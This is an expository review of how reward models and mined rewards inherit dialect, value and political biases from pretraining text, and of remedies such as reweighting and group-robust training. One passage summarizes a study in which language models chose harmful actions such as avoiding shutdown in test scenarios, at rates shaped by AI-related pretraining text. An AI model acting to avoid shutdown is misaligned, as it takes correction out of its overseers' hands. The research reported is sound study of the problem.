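*Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether preference training changes these associations. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B with three methods, one of which used a reward model that Mire and colleagues also tested and found to favor WME. The associations with AAL changed little under any of the methods, and they also changed little when the researchers translated the preference data into AAL. But Llama 3 was unusual before this training in associating both very unfavorable and very favorable traits with AAL. The experiment did not measure which dialect the trained models wrote in.

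### Other varieties and languages

Yang's perplexity measurements cover five varieties of English, all produced by a rule-based translator from the same WME texts:

| Variety | Perplexity relative to WME |
|---|---|
| Singaporean English | 4.92 |
| Indian English | 3.99 |
| AAL | 3.13 |
| Appalachian English | 2.10 |
| Chicano English | 1.46 |

A likelihood reward would penalize all five varieties, and African American Language (AAL) would not fare worst. The ranking may reflect the translation program as much as the varieties themselves, because the program can put more dialect features into a sentence than a real writer would.

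Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, added two Nigerian varieties and asked ten language models to judge speakers as tenants, neighbors and roommates. Across 260 sentences, perplexity relative to WME was 3.43 times as high for AAL, 2.76 times for Nigerian Pidgin and 0.65 times for Nigerian Standard English. A reward based on averaged likelihood would therefore score Nigerian Standard English above WME. However, a language model produced the Nigerian versions, and such text tends to have low perplexity.

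The models associated AAL and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than WME, and Nigerian Standard English with fewer. The effects were small, only modestly larger than the differences from replacing the dialect texts with trivial facts, such as liking red or blue. Some opposites also became more probable together, as "dirty" and "clean" did after AAL, so part of the effect is not a judgement about the speaker.

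Abdullah and Orji report a correlation of 0.92 between a variety's perplexity and its association with negative adjectives. If this held up, the varieties that a likelihood reward scores lowest would also be those whose speakers are described most negatively. But the correlation rests on four data points, one per variety, too few to establish a pattern.

The problem also occurs in German. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired sentences in seven regional dialects, including Bavarian, with standard German. Every model they tested associated the dialect speakers with more negative adjectives, and naming the dialect increased the bias.

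Models can also favor one standard variety of English over another. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports that language models mostly wrote American English unless the prompt asked for British English, and sometimes even then. Harvey and colleagues found that Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, gave worse answers to questions in less prestigious varieties. When asked "this here jacket machine washable?", it offered links to other jackets. None of these studies isolates a reward model's effect.

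### The missing test of a mined reward

A good test of mined rewards would need more than translation rules, because the results changed so much with human-written text. People who speak both AAL and WME could write each question and answer in both varieties, as they would type them to a chatbot. Other speakers could check that the versions match in meaning, length and formality. The test would also need an informal WME version and a misspelled one, to show whether AAL scored low because of informality or unusual spelling.

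The researcher would score both answers after both versions of the question. Write s(W, A) for the score of an AAL answer to a WME question, and so on. The advantage of the WME answer is then

D_W = s(W, W) − s(W, A) after a WME question,

D_A = s(A, W) − s(A, A) after an AAL question.

Half the sum, (D_W + D_A)/2, measures a general preference for WME. Half the difference, (D_W − D_A)/2, measures how strongly the reward favors answers in the user's own dialect. The averages from Mire and colleagues, 0.62 and 0.57, give roughly 0.6 for the general preference and 0.03 for matching the user's dialect.

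*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compares language models' perplexities on the same four combinations, and is the closest existing design to a dialect test of a likelihood reward. It splits each text into a context and a continuation, and treats a preference for continuations in the context's dialect as ideal.

Mined rewards should give different results in such a test. In the earlier example of two communities, the ideal likelihood and continuation rewards both favor matching by 1.71. But the likelihood reward also has a general preference of 1.02 for the majority's phrase, while the continuation reward has one of 1.03 for the minority's. A trained continuation reward that favored WME regardless of the question would therefore behave quite unlike the ideal one.

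To find the cause, a researcher could build every reward from one base model. The comparison would include a reward with an untrained scoring layer, continuation rewards with different negative samplers, a vote reward, a reward trained on annotated pairs, and the base model's likelihood. Each reward would need several training runs, in case its scoring of dialect varies between runs as much as the scoring of length did in the image-caption experiments.

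About 800 sets of questions and answers would give an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of a tenth of a standard deviation. The researcher could also pair a correct answer in AAL with a wrong one in WME and count how often the wrong answer scores higher. AAL speakers should also say whether they prefer the correct answer in AAL or in WME, since a reward that favors WME is a different problem for users who want AAL than for those who don't.

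## Which values reward models take from pretraining

A reward model could inherit preferences about more than dialect from its base model. A researcher can test for them by training reward models on the same preference pairs but with different base models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this for values in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Their reward models learned from preference pairs, not from web text or votes, but developers build mined rewards on the same families of language model, so mined rewards could inherit the same values.

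### One-word answers

The researchers give the reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then have it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, one at a time, and rank the tokens by score. Yang's test of dialect words used the same question.

Several members of the team introduced this search in 2025. They found that the choice of base model accounted for just over a quarter of the variation among ten reward models' rankings. One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference pairs. The model based on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the model based on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

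Christian and colleagues turned such lists into a measurement by grouping words with dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated. One dictionary covers agency, or concern with achieving individual goals (words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability"), and communion, or concern with forming and keeping relationships (words such as "love", "family" and "friendship"). A second covers five moral themes: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

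The main test used ten public reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To save computation, they scored only words from the dictionaries, but they searched the full vocabulary in other tests.

The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to "the best thing" than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing". The effects were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

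The reversal matters because a model that scored certain words higher regardless of the question would show the same pattern for both questions. Only care clearly reversed, and most of the other moral themes did not. Authority words, for example, ranked higher with the Llama-based models as both the best and the worst thing, which may reflect the words themselves more than the models' values.

Both families of reward models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger in the Gemma-based models. These averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

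Size complicates the comparison. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones have 3 or 8 billion.

### The reward between two language models

If the reward models inherited this difference, it should already exist in the language models they came from. Christian and colleagues ranked 82 nouns by the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to each one as an answer. They found the same pattern, including the reversal, in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions.

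This result bears most directly on mined rewards, because the log-probability of a one-word answer is its likelihood reward. A likelihood reward taken from the pretrained Llama model would rank agency words higher than one taken from Gemma, even before the developer collected any preference data.

The difference between two language models also defines a reward. Rearranging the earlier formula for the ideal trained model gives the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2:

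r(x, y) = c(x) + β log [π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)],

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, β is the weight of the drift penalty, and c(x) is the same for every answer to that prompt. This is called an implicit reward. Nobody has to have trained one model from the other, so the formula also works for Gemma and Llama.

The raw ratio has a practical flaw. Suppose a meaningless token has a probability of one in a trillion under the first model and one in a million under the second. Its log ratio is 13.8. If "Freedom" goes from 0.1 to 0.5, its log ratio is only 1.6, although that is the change a user would notice. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, p and q:

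½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

"Freedom" now scores 0.48 and the meaningless token about 0.000007.

The score was tested on a copy of Gemma trained to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" or "tradition". Those ten words were the weighted score's top ten tokens. Weighting by the second model's probability alone worked equally well, but the average has the advantage that swapping the two models reverses the ranking.

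For the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, the highest-scoring token was "Freedom", while "Love" came second from last, just ahead of a formatting mark. Christian and colleagues then compared instruction-tuned models from the two families in 21 pairings, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and the gap generally grew with model size. Differences in size among the ten public reward models therefore cannot fully explain the pattern, though this comparison used only one question and two words.

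### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and data for both. They trained one model from each on about 77,000 Skywork preference pairs, and others on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a larger collection, Unified Feedback.

With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start of training, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps, and then stopped narrowing. The number of pairs affected the gap, but their source made little difference. Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating the gap takes roughly 100,000 pairs.

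A reward model built on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the other two models did not close even after the largest training run.

Another team had trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on more than 630,000 pairs, and the two still differed greatly. But that team kept each language model's next-token layer and used regularization, an extra training term, to preserve its ability to write. This may also have preserved its values, so the result does not mean that 630,000 pairs would be too few in ordinary training.

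The estimate of 100,000 pairs also depends on Christian and colleagues' use of low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Training all the weights might close more of the gap with the same data.

For mined rewards, the content of the pairs probably matters more than their number. Fan and colleagues' continuation reward was trained on roughly 222,000 comparisons, but they only covered which passage continued a page of mathematics. Training on them should do little to change how the model scores "freedom" relative to "love". A reward trained on Reddit votes might change more, since users vote on advice about families and careers. Nobody seems to have tested either kind of reward.

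Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar pattern in language models rather than reward models. They analyzed the models' answers with a theory of polite speech, which treats speech as a compromise between competing goals. The largest shifts in how the models balanced these goals came early in training. The base model and its pretraining data had more persistent effects than the choice of feedback dataset or training method.

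Pretraining also seems to supply the concepts that these values depend on. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found separate directions for all five moral themes in language models' internal representations after pretraining alone. Later training altered these directions. But a model can represent sanctity without favoring it, so this finding does not explain why one family favors "Freedom".

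Christian and colleagues' experiments show that reward models inherit values from language models, but they cannot show which documents or communities those values came from. Llama and Gemma differ in their corpora, filters, tokenizers, architecture and training, and any of these could affect the values that reward models inherit from them.

### Changing the text

To connect values to particular text, researchers have to keep the model the same and change the corpus. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues continued pretraining two older language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of similar size. Each corpus came from either news sites or Reddit and leaned left, right or neither way. The researchers removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful.

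They then gave the models the 62 statements of the Political Compass test, which places people on a social and an economic scale from −10 to 10. After training on left-leaning Reddit text, RoBERTa moved from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, where lower scores are more liberal. This was the most striking case, but most shifts were small. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 and news text by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

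In a second part of the study, which is closer to reward modeling, Feng and colleagues trained each partisan version of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same labeled examples. The version trained on left-leaning Reddit text scored 89.8 on hate speech against Black people and 85.1 on hate speech against white people. The version trained on right-leaning Reddit text scored 88.0 and 86.9. These differences are small, but they remained after identical training on tens of thousands of labels, much as the gap between Llama and Gemma remained after training on identical preference pairs.

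In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tried a similar change on a newer model. They collected 52,304 articles that exist in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia xAI produces with its Grok model. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each encyclopedia's version of the articles and had both copies debate simulated users.

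The copy trained on Wikipedia accepted arguments from left-leaning users more often than arguments from right-leaning users, by 13.1 percentage points after statistical adjustment. For the copy trained on Grokipedia, the difference was −1.2 points. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the differences were 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia. The original Qwen3-8B already leaned the same way as the Wikipedia copy. Political differences between the encyclopedias may not be the only cause, because people wrote most of Wikipedia and a language model wrote Grokipedia.

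The cleanest experiment changed the corpus from the start of pretraining, though it studied how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters each, mostly on text from DCLM, and varied only the documents about AI. Each test described a situation and gave the model a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each base model picked the harmful action.

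| Pretraining text | Questions the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, which included 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added good examples still picked the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with the ordinary corpus.

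So a small share of the pretraining text can change a model's choices, and a large set of preference pairs need not erase the change. But language models wrote the added documents specifically for these questions, about 2,800 per question, and text from a community that writes 1% of the web would not be targeted in this way. Puzzlingly, the model given added bad examples behaved better after the further training than the one given the ordinary corpus, so the values in a text do not always carry over in a simple way.

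### What ordinary corpora contain

The political leaning of an ordinary corpus is harder to connect to a model's values. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples of the training data for three open models. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents had a clear political leaning. Among these, there were 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, depending on the corpus.

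The imbalance was greater in the data for later training. For OLMo 3, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was 1.8 in the main pretraining corpus, 6.3 in the example conversations and 4.5 in the preference pairs. On this measure, a reward mined from web text might lean less to the left than one trained on preference pairs. However, the ratio compares only document counts and does not measure which answers were marked as chosen in the pairs.

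Ceron and colleagues also compared each corpus with the model trained on it on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, and found an average correlation of 0.88. They warn that this does not prove the text caused the models' positions. The evidence is weaker still because the pretraining corpora have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own.

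### Text from other periods

Texts from different centuries offer a much larger contrast in values. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, retrained a sentence encoder, a program that converts sentences into lists of numbers, on old books, news, and a mixture of religious texts and constitutions. To measure the moral standing of an action, they put it into questions such as "Should I …?" and calculated

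cos(question, "yes" answer) − cos(question, "no" answer),

where cos measures how similar two sentences' numbers are. They averaged the result over ten questions and ranked the actions. In the table, 1 is the most acceptable and the lowest ranks are around 125.

| Action | Books, 1510–1699 | Books, 1700–1799 | Books, 1800–1899 | News, 2008–09 | Religious texts and constitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
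| Go to church | 110 | 73 | 57 | 27 | 11 |
| Become a good parent | 26 | 75 | 3 | 9 | 31 |
| Divorce my wife | 47 | 28 | 123 | 125 | 96 |
| Kill people | 75 | 98 | 122 | 84 | 67 |

Some of these ranks are plausible, such as the high rank of churchgoing in the religious texts. Others make no sense as history, such as those implying that readers in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries thought killing people more acceptable than going to church.

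The method has several faults that could produce such results. "Travel to Germany" ranked second in the religious texts and constitutions, although the phrase does not occur in them. The encoder had already learned from modern forums, news and Wikipedia, so its scores mix old and new text. Pleasant words also raise its scores. "Harm people" scored −0.058, but harming "good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scored 0.019. The study shows that changing the corpus changes the scores, but it is poor evidence of what people in any period valued.

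Newer projects pretrain only on old text, rather than starting from a model trained on modern text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) used Polish text from before 1918. When prompted with a period phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia, the smaller of its two models produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper, while the larger one invented population figures. The larger model continued a neutral news opening with a birth notice. These are only a few samples, but they suggest that a corpus's prejudices can fail to appear until a prompt raises the subject.

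In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had people today talk to Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. They warn that its answers do not establish what people believed at the time. Publishers and archives determined which writing survived, as crawlers and filters determine which web text enters a corpus.

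### Matching reward models to survey groups

Surveys allow a more direct comparison with living people. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven public reward models, trained mainly on preference pairs, on 493 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Each model scored every answer option, and a formula converted the scores for each question into percentages that added up to 100. Elle then measured how close these percentages were to the survey answers of 60 groups, defined by features such as income, religion and region.

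The best-matched groups included people in the American South, people with less formal education, people with incomes below $30,000 and people who gave their party as "Other". The worst-matched included some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. The order of the groups was fairly similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. It was most consistent for income (0.91) and barely consistent for US citizenship (0.05).

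These results do not necessarily mean that reward models hold the opinions of poorer Southerners. For questions with ordered options, the measure is

match = 1 − (distance between the two sets of percentages) / (number of options − 1),

where the distance is how far, on average, answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. Imagine a reward model that gives four options the same score, so that each gets 25%. A group that splits evenly matches it perfectly. A group that splits 70%, 20%, 10% and 0% gets a match of only 0.63. A reward model with no opinion would therefore seem to represent divided groups and to neglect groups with strong shared views. This could explain the poor match with people at the political extremes. Comparing each reward model with one that scores every option equally would show how much of the pattern remains.

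*EVALUESTEER* (2025) tests whether reward models can adjust to a user's stated values. It describes users along two dimensions from the World Values Survey, which has data from more than 90 countries. These dimensions explain 70–75% of the variation in values between cultures, but they leave out much of what distinguishes people within the same culture.

### Whether the answers are stable

Critics object that a language model's survey answers may not reflect any stable opinion. Elle cites a 2024 study led by Paul Röttger, which found that models often refuse, give invalid answers or change their answers when the format changes. Christian and colleagues also acknowledge disagreement about how stable models' preferences are, citing the 2025 paper *Randomness, not Representation* by Ariba Khan and two colleagues.

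Scoring the options with a reward model avoids refusals and off-topic answers, but the scores are still sensitive to wording. Christian and colleagues got consistent results across 54 questions, but all of them were close variations on what the best or worst thing in the world is. A reward model could rank "freedom" first on these questions and still score a long answer about caring for an elderly parent above one about pursuing a career.

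Language models' answers sometimes change systematically with a question's wording. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) sets out a test of whether a model's answer moves towards the political side that the question's vocabulary suggests, rather than varying at random. The test also varies the assumptions in the question and what the user says about themselves. Elbouanani and colleagues found that models accepted an argument for the same position 13.6 percentage points more often when it came from a left-leaning user than from a right-leaning one. However, each user argued from their own values, so the arguments differed too.

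Repeated questioning can separate a weak opinion from noise. Ceron and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of 72 versions of every statement. The base models were still less consistent than the models with further training, and the base model Pythia gave so many invalid answers that its correlation with its corpus was not statistically significant. A likelihood reward taken from the same base model would avoid invalid answers by scoring every option, but a researcher would still need many wordings to distinguish the model's opinion from its preference for certain phrasings.

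## Reweighting and other remedies

When a group has written little of a corpus, a developer can count that group's documents more heavily. Pollsters do the same when a sample contains too few young people. The developer first has to decide what mix of groups the corpus should have had.

### Weights for a chosen mix

Let c_g be group g's share of the corpus and t_g the share the developer wants it to have. Each of the group's documents then gets the weight

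w_g = t_g / c_g.

In the earlier example of two communities, A wrote 95% of the corpus and B wrote 5%. To make them count equally, a developer would give A's documents a weight of 0.5 / 0.95, or 0.53, and B's documents a weight of 0.5 / 0.05, or 10.

Unequal weights make any estimate noisier, because a few documents now have a large influence on it. A formula from the statistician Leslie Kish converts a weighted sample into the number of equally weighted documents that would give the same precision:

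n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

With 950 documents from A and 50 from B, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 5,263, so the 1,000 documents carry about as much information as 190 equally weighted ones. This assumes that the quantity the developer is estimating varies equally within both groups.

After a neutral prompt, the reweighted probabilities are

P(a | p) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11,

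P(b | p) = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.155.

Weighting the communities equally changes the likelihood reward from favoring phrase a by 2.05 to favoring phrase b by log(0.155 / 0.11), or 0.34. The phrases still get different rewards because community B uses b more often than community A uses a.

The continuation reward still scores the two phrases equally. It compares how common a phrase is after the prompt (the chosen text) with how common it is in random passages (the rejected text), and the weights multiply both frequencies by the same factor, which is 6.3 for phrase b. The scores stay equal only if the developer reweights both kinds of text. Reweighting the chosen text alone would give b an advantage of 2.40.

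Reweighting affects the continuation reward when the prompt contains clues about the writer. The new weights multiply by 19 the odds that B wrote any given prompt, so a prompt that was 60% likely to be B's becomes 97% likely.

| Prompt, in the original corpus | Likelihood reward, before | Likelihood reward, after | Continuation reward, before | Continuation reward, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | a by 2.05 | b by 0.34 | tie | tie |
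| 99% likely to be A's | a by 2.73 | a by 1.10 | a by 0.68 | a by 1.45 |
| 60% likely to be B's | b by 0.69 | b by 2.41 | b by 2.75 | b by 2.07 |

Averaged over the last two prompts, the continuation reward's general preference for b falls from 1.03 to 0.31. The likelihood reward goes from preferring a by 1.02 to preferring b by 0.65.

These are ideal rewards. In a training set as small as the one Fan and colleagues used, phrase b would appear in only about two true continuations, and a larger weight doesn't add examples.

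### Reweighted samples of social media

Survey researchers call this adjustment post-stratification. It is easier in a poll, where people state their age and income, than on social media, where researchers usually have to guess.

Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, tested reweighting on 6.06 million Twitter users in 2,041 US counties. They used the language of each county's tweets to predict four health statistics, including deaths from heart disease and average life satisfaction. They also estimated each user's age, gender, income and education from the tweets. By these estimates, in the average county about 40% of users had a bachelor's degree, compared with 22% of residents, and the median user was 22 years old, compared with 39 for residents.

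Weighting the users to match the census mostly made the predictions worse, though it should have improved them. Without weights, the correlation between predicted and actual figures averaged 0.640. Correcting for age reduced it to 0.487 and correcting for income to 0.599. Correcting for education raised it slightly, to 0.648, and correcting for gender made almost no difference. All six attempts to correct for several traits at once reduced the correlation.

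Giorgi and colleagues identified two causes. Their estimates of users' traits were too close to the average, and some groups had so few users in a county that their weights became extreme. To limit the weights, they merged small groups with their neighbors and treated each county as if it had k extra users who matched the census. Suppose one of a county's 100 users belongs to an income bracket that contains 20% of the residents. Without the extra users, the bracket's weight is 0.20 / 0.01, or 20. With k = 10, its share of users becomes (1 + 10 × 0.20) / 110, or 2.7%, and the weight falls to 7.3.

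With these changes, weighting raised the share of variation that the predictions explained by 17.8% on average, and by 53.0% for life satisfaction. The researchers chose their settings using the same accuracy scores, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated. Still, a developer who reweights web text would be wise to use a few broad groups and limit the largest weights.

Other work on online samples gives less reason to expect reweighting to have a large effect. Weighting by age and sex made little difference to the estimates in *Using an online sample to learn about an offline population* (2019). *How Biased is the Population of Facebook Users?* (2020) provides correction factors for seven traits, such as education and political leaning, but developers could apply them only to text whose writers' traits they know.

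*Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (2019) estimates how likely each demographic group is to be on a platform. It assumes that within a country, everyone in the same demographic group is equally likely to join. This assumption is riskier for estimating norms than for counting people, because people who join a forum may want different things from people in the same group who don't.

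### Weights that training chooses

Some methods adjust the weights during training. In group-robust training, the model minimises its loss on whichever group it currently fits worst:

min over models of (max over groups g of L_g).

After each step, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η controls how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights so they add up to one. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.3 and 0.7, one step with η = 1 changes the weights to 0.40 and 0.60.

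Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied this method to survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the chosen response was a country's most popular answer and the rejected one was another answer picked at random. They trained the language model Gemma 2B directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model, and included the country in the prompt. The method improved results for the country the model fitted worst and narrowed the gap between countries, compared with ordinary preference training.

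Simulations by Ramesh and colleagues show why weighting by group size may not be enough. When two groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, weights based on size had no effect, while the group-robust method reduced the worst group's loss. The survey data may contain a similar case. If they number the countries in the order they list them, the model fitted Egypt and Japan worst. Japan had the most data of the five countries, so weighting by size would have reduced its influence even though the model already fitted it badly.

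A group can also have a high loss because its members disagree or vote carelessly, and extra weight then makes the model fit noise. *STaR-DRO* (2026) warns that this risk is greater with preference data, which typically has few examples per group.

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, reduce this problem by subtracting the loss of a reference model, so that text which is simply hard to predict does not attract more weight. They trained a 280-million-parameter reference model, then used a second model of the same size to find which sources still had the most room for improvement. The average weights from that run set the mix for a model with 8 billion parameters. These are some of the weights for the Pile, a corpus with 22 sources:

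| Source | Default share | DoReMi share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Biomedical papers from PubMed Central | 10.7% | 0.5% |

The larger model predicted text from all 22 sources better, even those with reduced shares, and its accuracy on five tasks rose by an average of 6.5 points. But the weights reflect what helps a model learn, not how many people write in a certain way. When Xie and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model to choose the weights, the source that gained most was no longer Common Crawl but a collection of pages linked from Reddit. The weights therefore varied with the size of the model used to choose them, which can hardly determine the share a community deserves.

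A newer method could even reduce the weight of a minority dialect. *Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the mix of text fixed and weights each subject's errors in proportion to 1/√loss. This raised scores on five knowledge, mathematics and coding benchmarks by an average of 7.84 points. If a developer treated AAL and WME as separate subjects, with losses of 3.06 and 2.50 nats per token, a gap of the size Yang found in base models, each AAL token would count about 10% less than a WME token. DoReMi might instead give AAL more weight if its small model could still improve a lot on AAL.

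Weights of this kind also depend on how the developer divides the corpus. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a better method of choosing weights cannot recover distinctions that the division erased. The Pile, for example, treats its Common Crawl pages as one group, so no weight for that group can increase the share of AAL within it. The weights can also be unstable, and *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) found that DoReMi's weights can swing widely during training.

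### Tests on reward models

Reweighting has had modest success with reward models trained on preference pairs. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni et al., 2026) tested it on two datasets in which the minorities are users with unusual preferences, rather than dialect groups or communities. In Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences have the least support among other users. In DSP, the researchers assigned each user one of five types of preference, and three of the types had only 5% of users each.

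The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score for everybody | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Told which user is asking | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Reweighted towards the minority | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

On DSP, the single score predicted minority users' choices less accurately than a coin toss. It reflected the majority's preferences, which were often the opposite of the minority's. Most of the improvement came from giving the reward model information about the user. Compared with that version, reweighting raised accuracy for minorities by about 3 points on both datasets, but lowered it for the majority by 2 points on DSP.

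PAFO trains a specialist reward model for each group, then trains one model to reproduce the score differences of whichever specialist fits the user. In use, this final model needs information about the user but not group labels. A specialist alone would not serve both groups well, since after extra training on minority data, the DSP specialist correctly predicted 82.7% of the minority's choices but only 49.4% of the majority's.

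The earlier example of two communities with opposite votes helps explain why reweighting is limited. A reward trained on the pooled votes always picks answer A, which suits 80% of the larger community but only 20% of the smaller one. If the developer gives the communities equal weight, the two answers tie and the reward picks at random, which suits 50% of people in each community. A reward that takes the community as an input can suit 80% of each.

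Developers can also build fairness into the training objective. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, take the probability that the reward model gives to the response people preferred, average it within each group, and limit the gap between groups:

|q_i − q_j| ≤ τ for every pair of groups i and j.

Training adds a penalty when a gap is too large and adjusts the size of the penalty as it goes. In a test on US census employment data, which involved no language, one version of the method reduced the gap from 0.037 to 0.007 without losing accuracy. Choi and colleagues report that the method also reduced demographic bias in several language models.

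Their guarantee depends on n, the number of examples from the smallest group. One part of the possible error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many examples from that group. The constraint also takes the preference labels as given. If WME speakers had labeled all the pairs that involve AAL, a reward could satisfy the constraint by reproducing those speakers' judgements equally well for everyone.

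### Wrong labels and missing writers

A developer who wants to give AAL more weight has to find it first. Judging by the annotator checks that Deas and colleagues report for C4, at most about 22 of every 100 texts the classifier labeled AAL both contain features of AAL and seem to come from a native speaker. A developer who relied on those labels would give the rest the same extra weight.

The weights would also have to be very large. Texts labeled AAL make up 0.07% of C4, so raising them to 5% requires a weight of about 71. The same weight would apply to the rap lyrics and the advertisements in imitation slang among them. A reward trained on the reweighted corpus could learn a caricature of AAL more thoroughly than one trained on the original.

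Better labels create a privacy problem, because they require the developer to infer people's race or income from their writing. Giorgi and colleagues studied public tweets but still decided not to release their estimates for individual users. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more AAL without speakers' consent can increase risks to their privacy. Large weights add to the risk, since language models are more likely to memorise text they train on repeatedly.

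Reweighting cannot represent people who wrote nothing, because they have no posts to weight. More often, a group has a few members online who differ from the rest. For example, few Americans aged 65 and over use Reddit, and giving their posts more weight would increase the influence of older Reddit users rather than represent older people in general.

One useful correction for forums is to count each writer equally instead of each post, which requires no demographic labels. In the earlier example of a forum with 1,000 members, the 100 most active wrote 80% of the posts, and a group with 30% of the members wrote 14% of them. By Kish's formula, the posts represent only about 155 equally active people. If every member has posted, counting each member once restores the group's share to 30%. This doesn't work for anonymous votes or for web pages without authors.

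### Changing the text or the comparisons

Developers can also adjust the quality filter to admit more text. In the earlier example, a grammatical feature of a dialect appeared in one favored text in 10,000 and one web page in 1,000, so a page with the feature scored 0.09 and a similar page without it scored 0.50. Suppose the developer replaced 0.9% of the favored texts with good writing in the dialect, and one in ten of the new texts had the feature. The feature would then be almost equally common in both collections, and the page with the feature would score about 0.50.

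This small change has a large effect, and the developer needs to know the origin of only the new texts. The usual favored sources could be much more varied. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the web domains in a public copy of OpenAI's collection of Reddit-linked pages supplied 75% of its documents, with British and American news sites the most common. They argue that choosing any set of favored texts means adopting some language ideology, so the right choice depends on what the corpus is for. But a new filter can admit only pages that the crawler saved, and there is little natural AAL conversation on the web.

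Changing the rejected text is more promising for continuation rewards. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* uses altered captions as rejected text, which keeps the author and style of the originals. A simple program made 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds. Training only a small scoring layer on 15,000 of these pairs gave accuracy 3 to 4 points higher than training it on the same number of curated pairs.

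This method would remove the advantage of either phrase in the two communities. Suppose each rejected text keeps the writer's phrase but changes a correct statement to an incorrect one, or the reverse. Phrases a and b are then each as common in the rejected text as in the chosen text. The ideal reward therefore scores the two phrases equally on every prompt, even one that B obviously wrote. If 80% of the original statements are correct, the correct version scores 1.39 higher than the incorrect one with either phrase.

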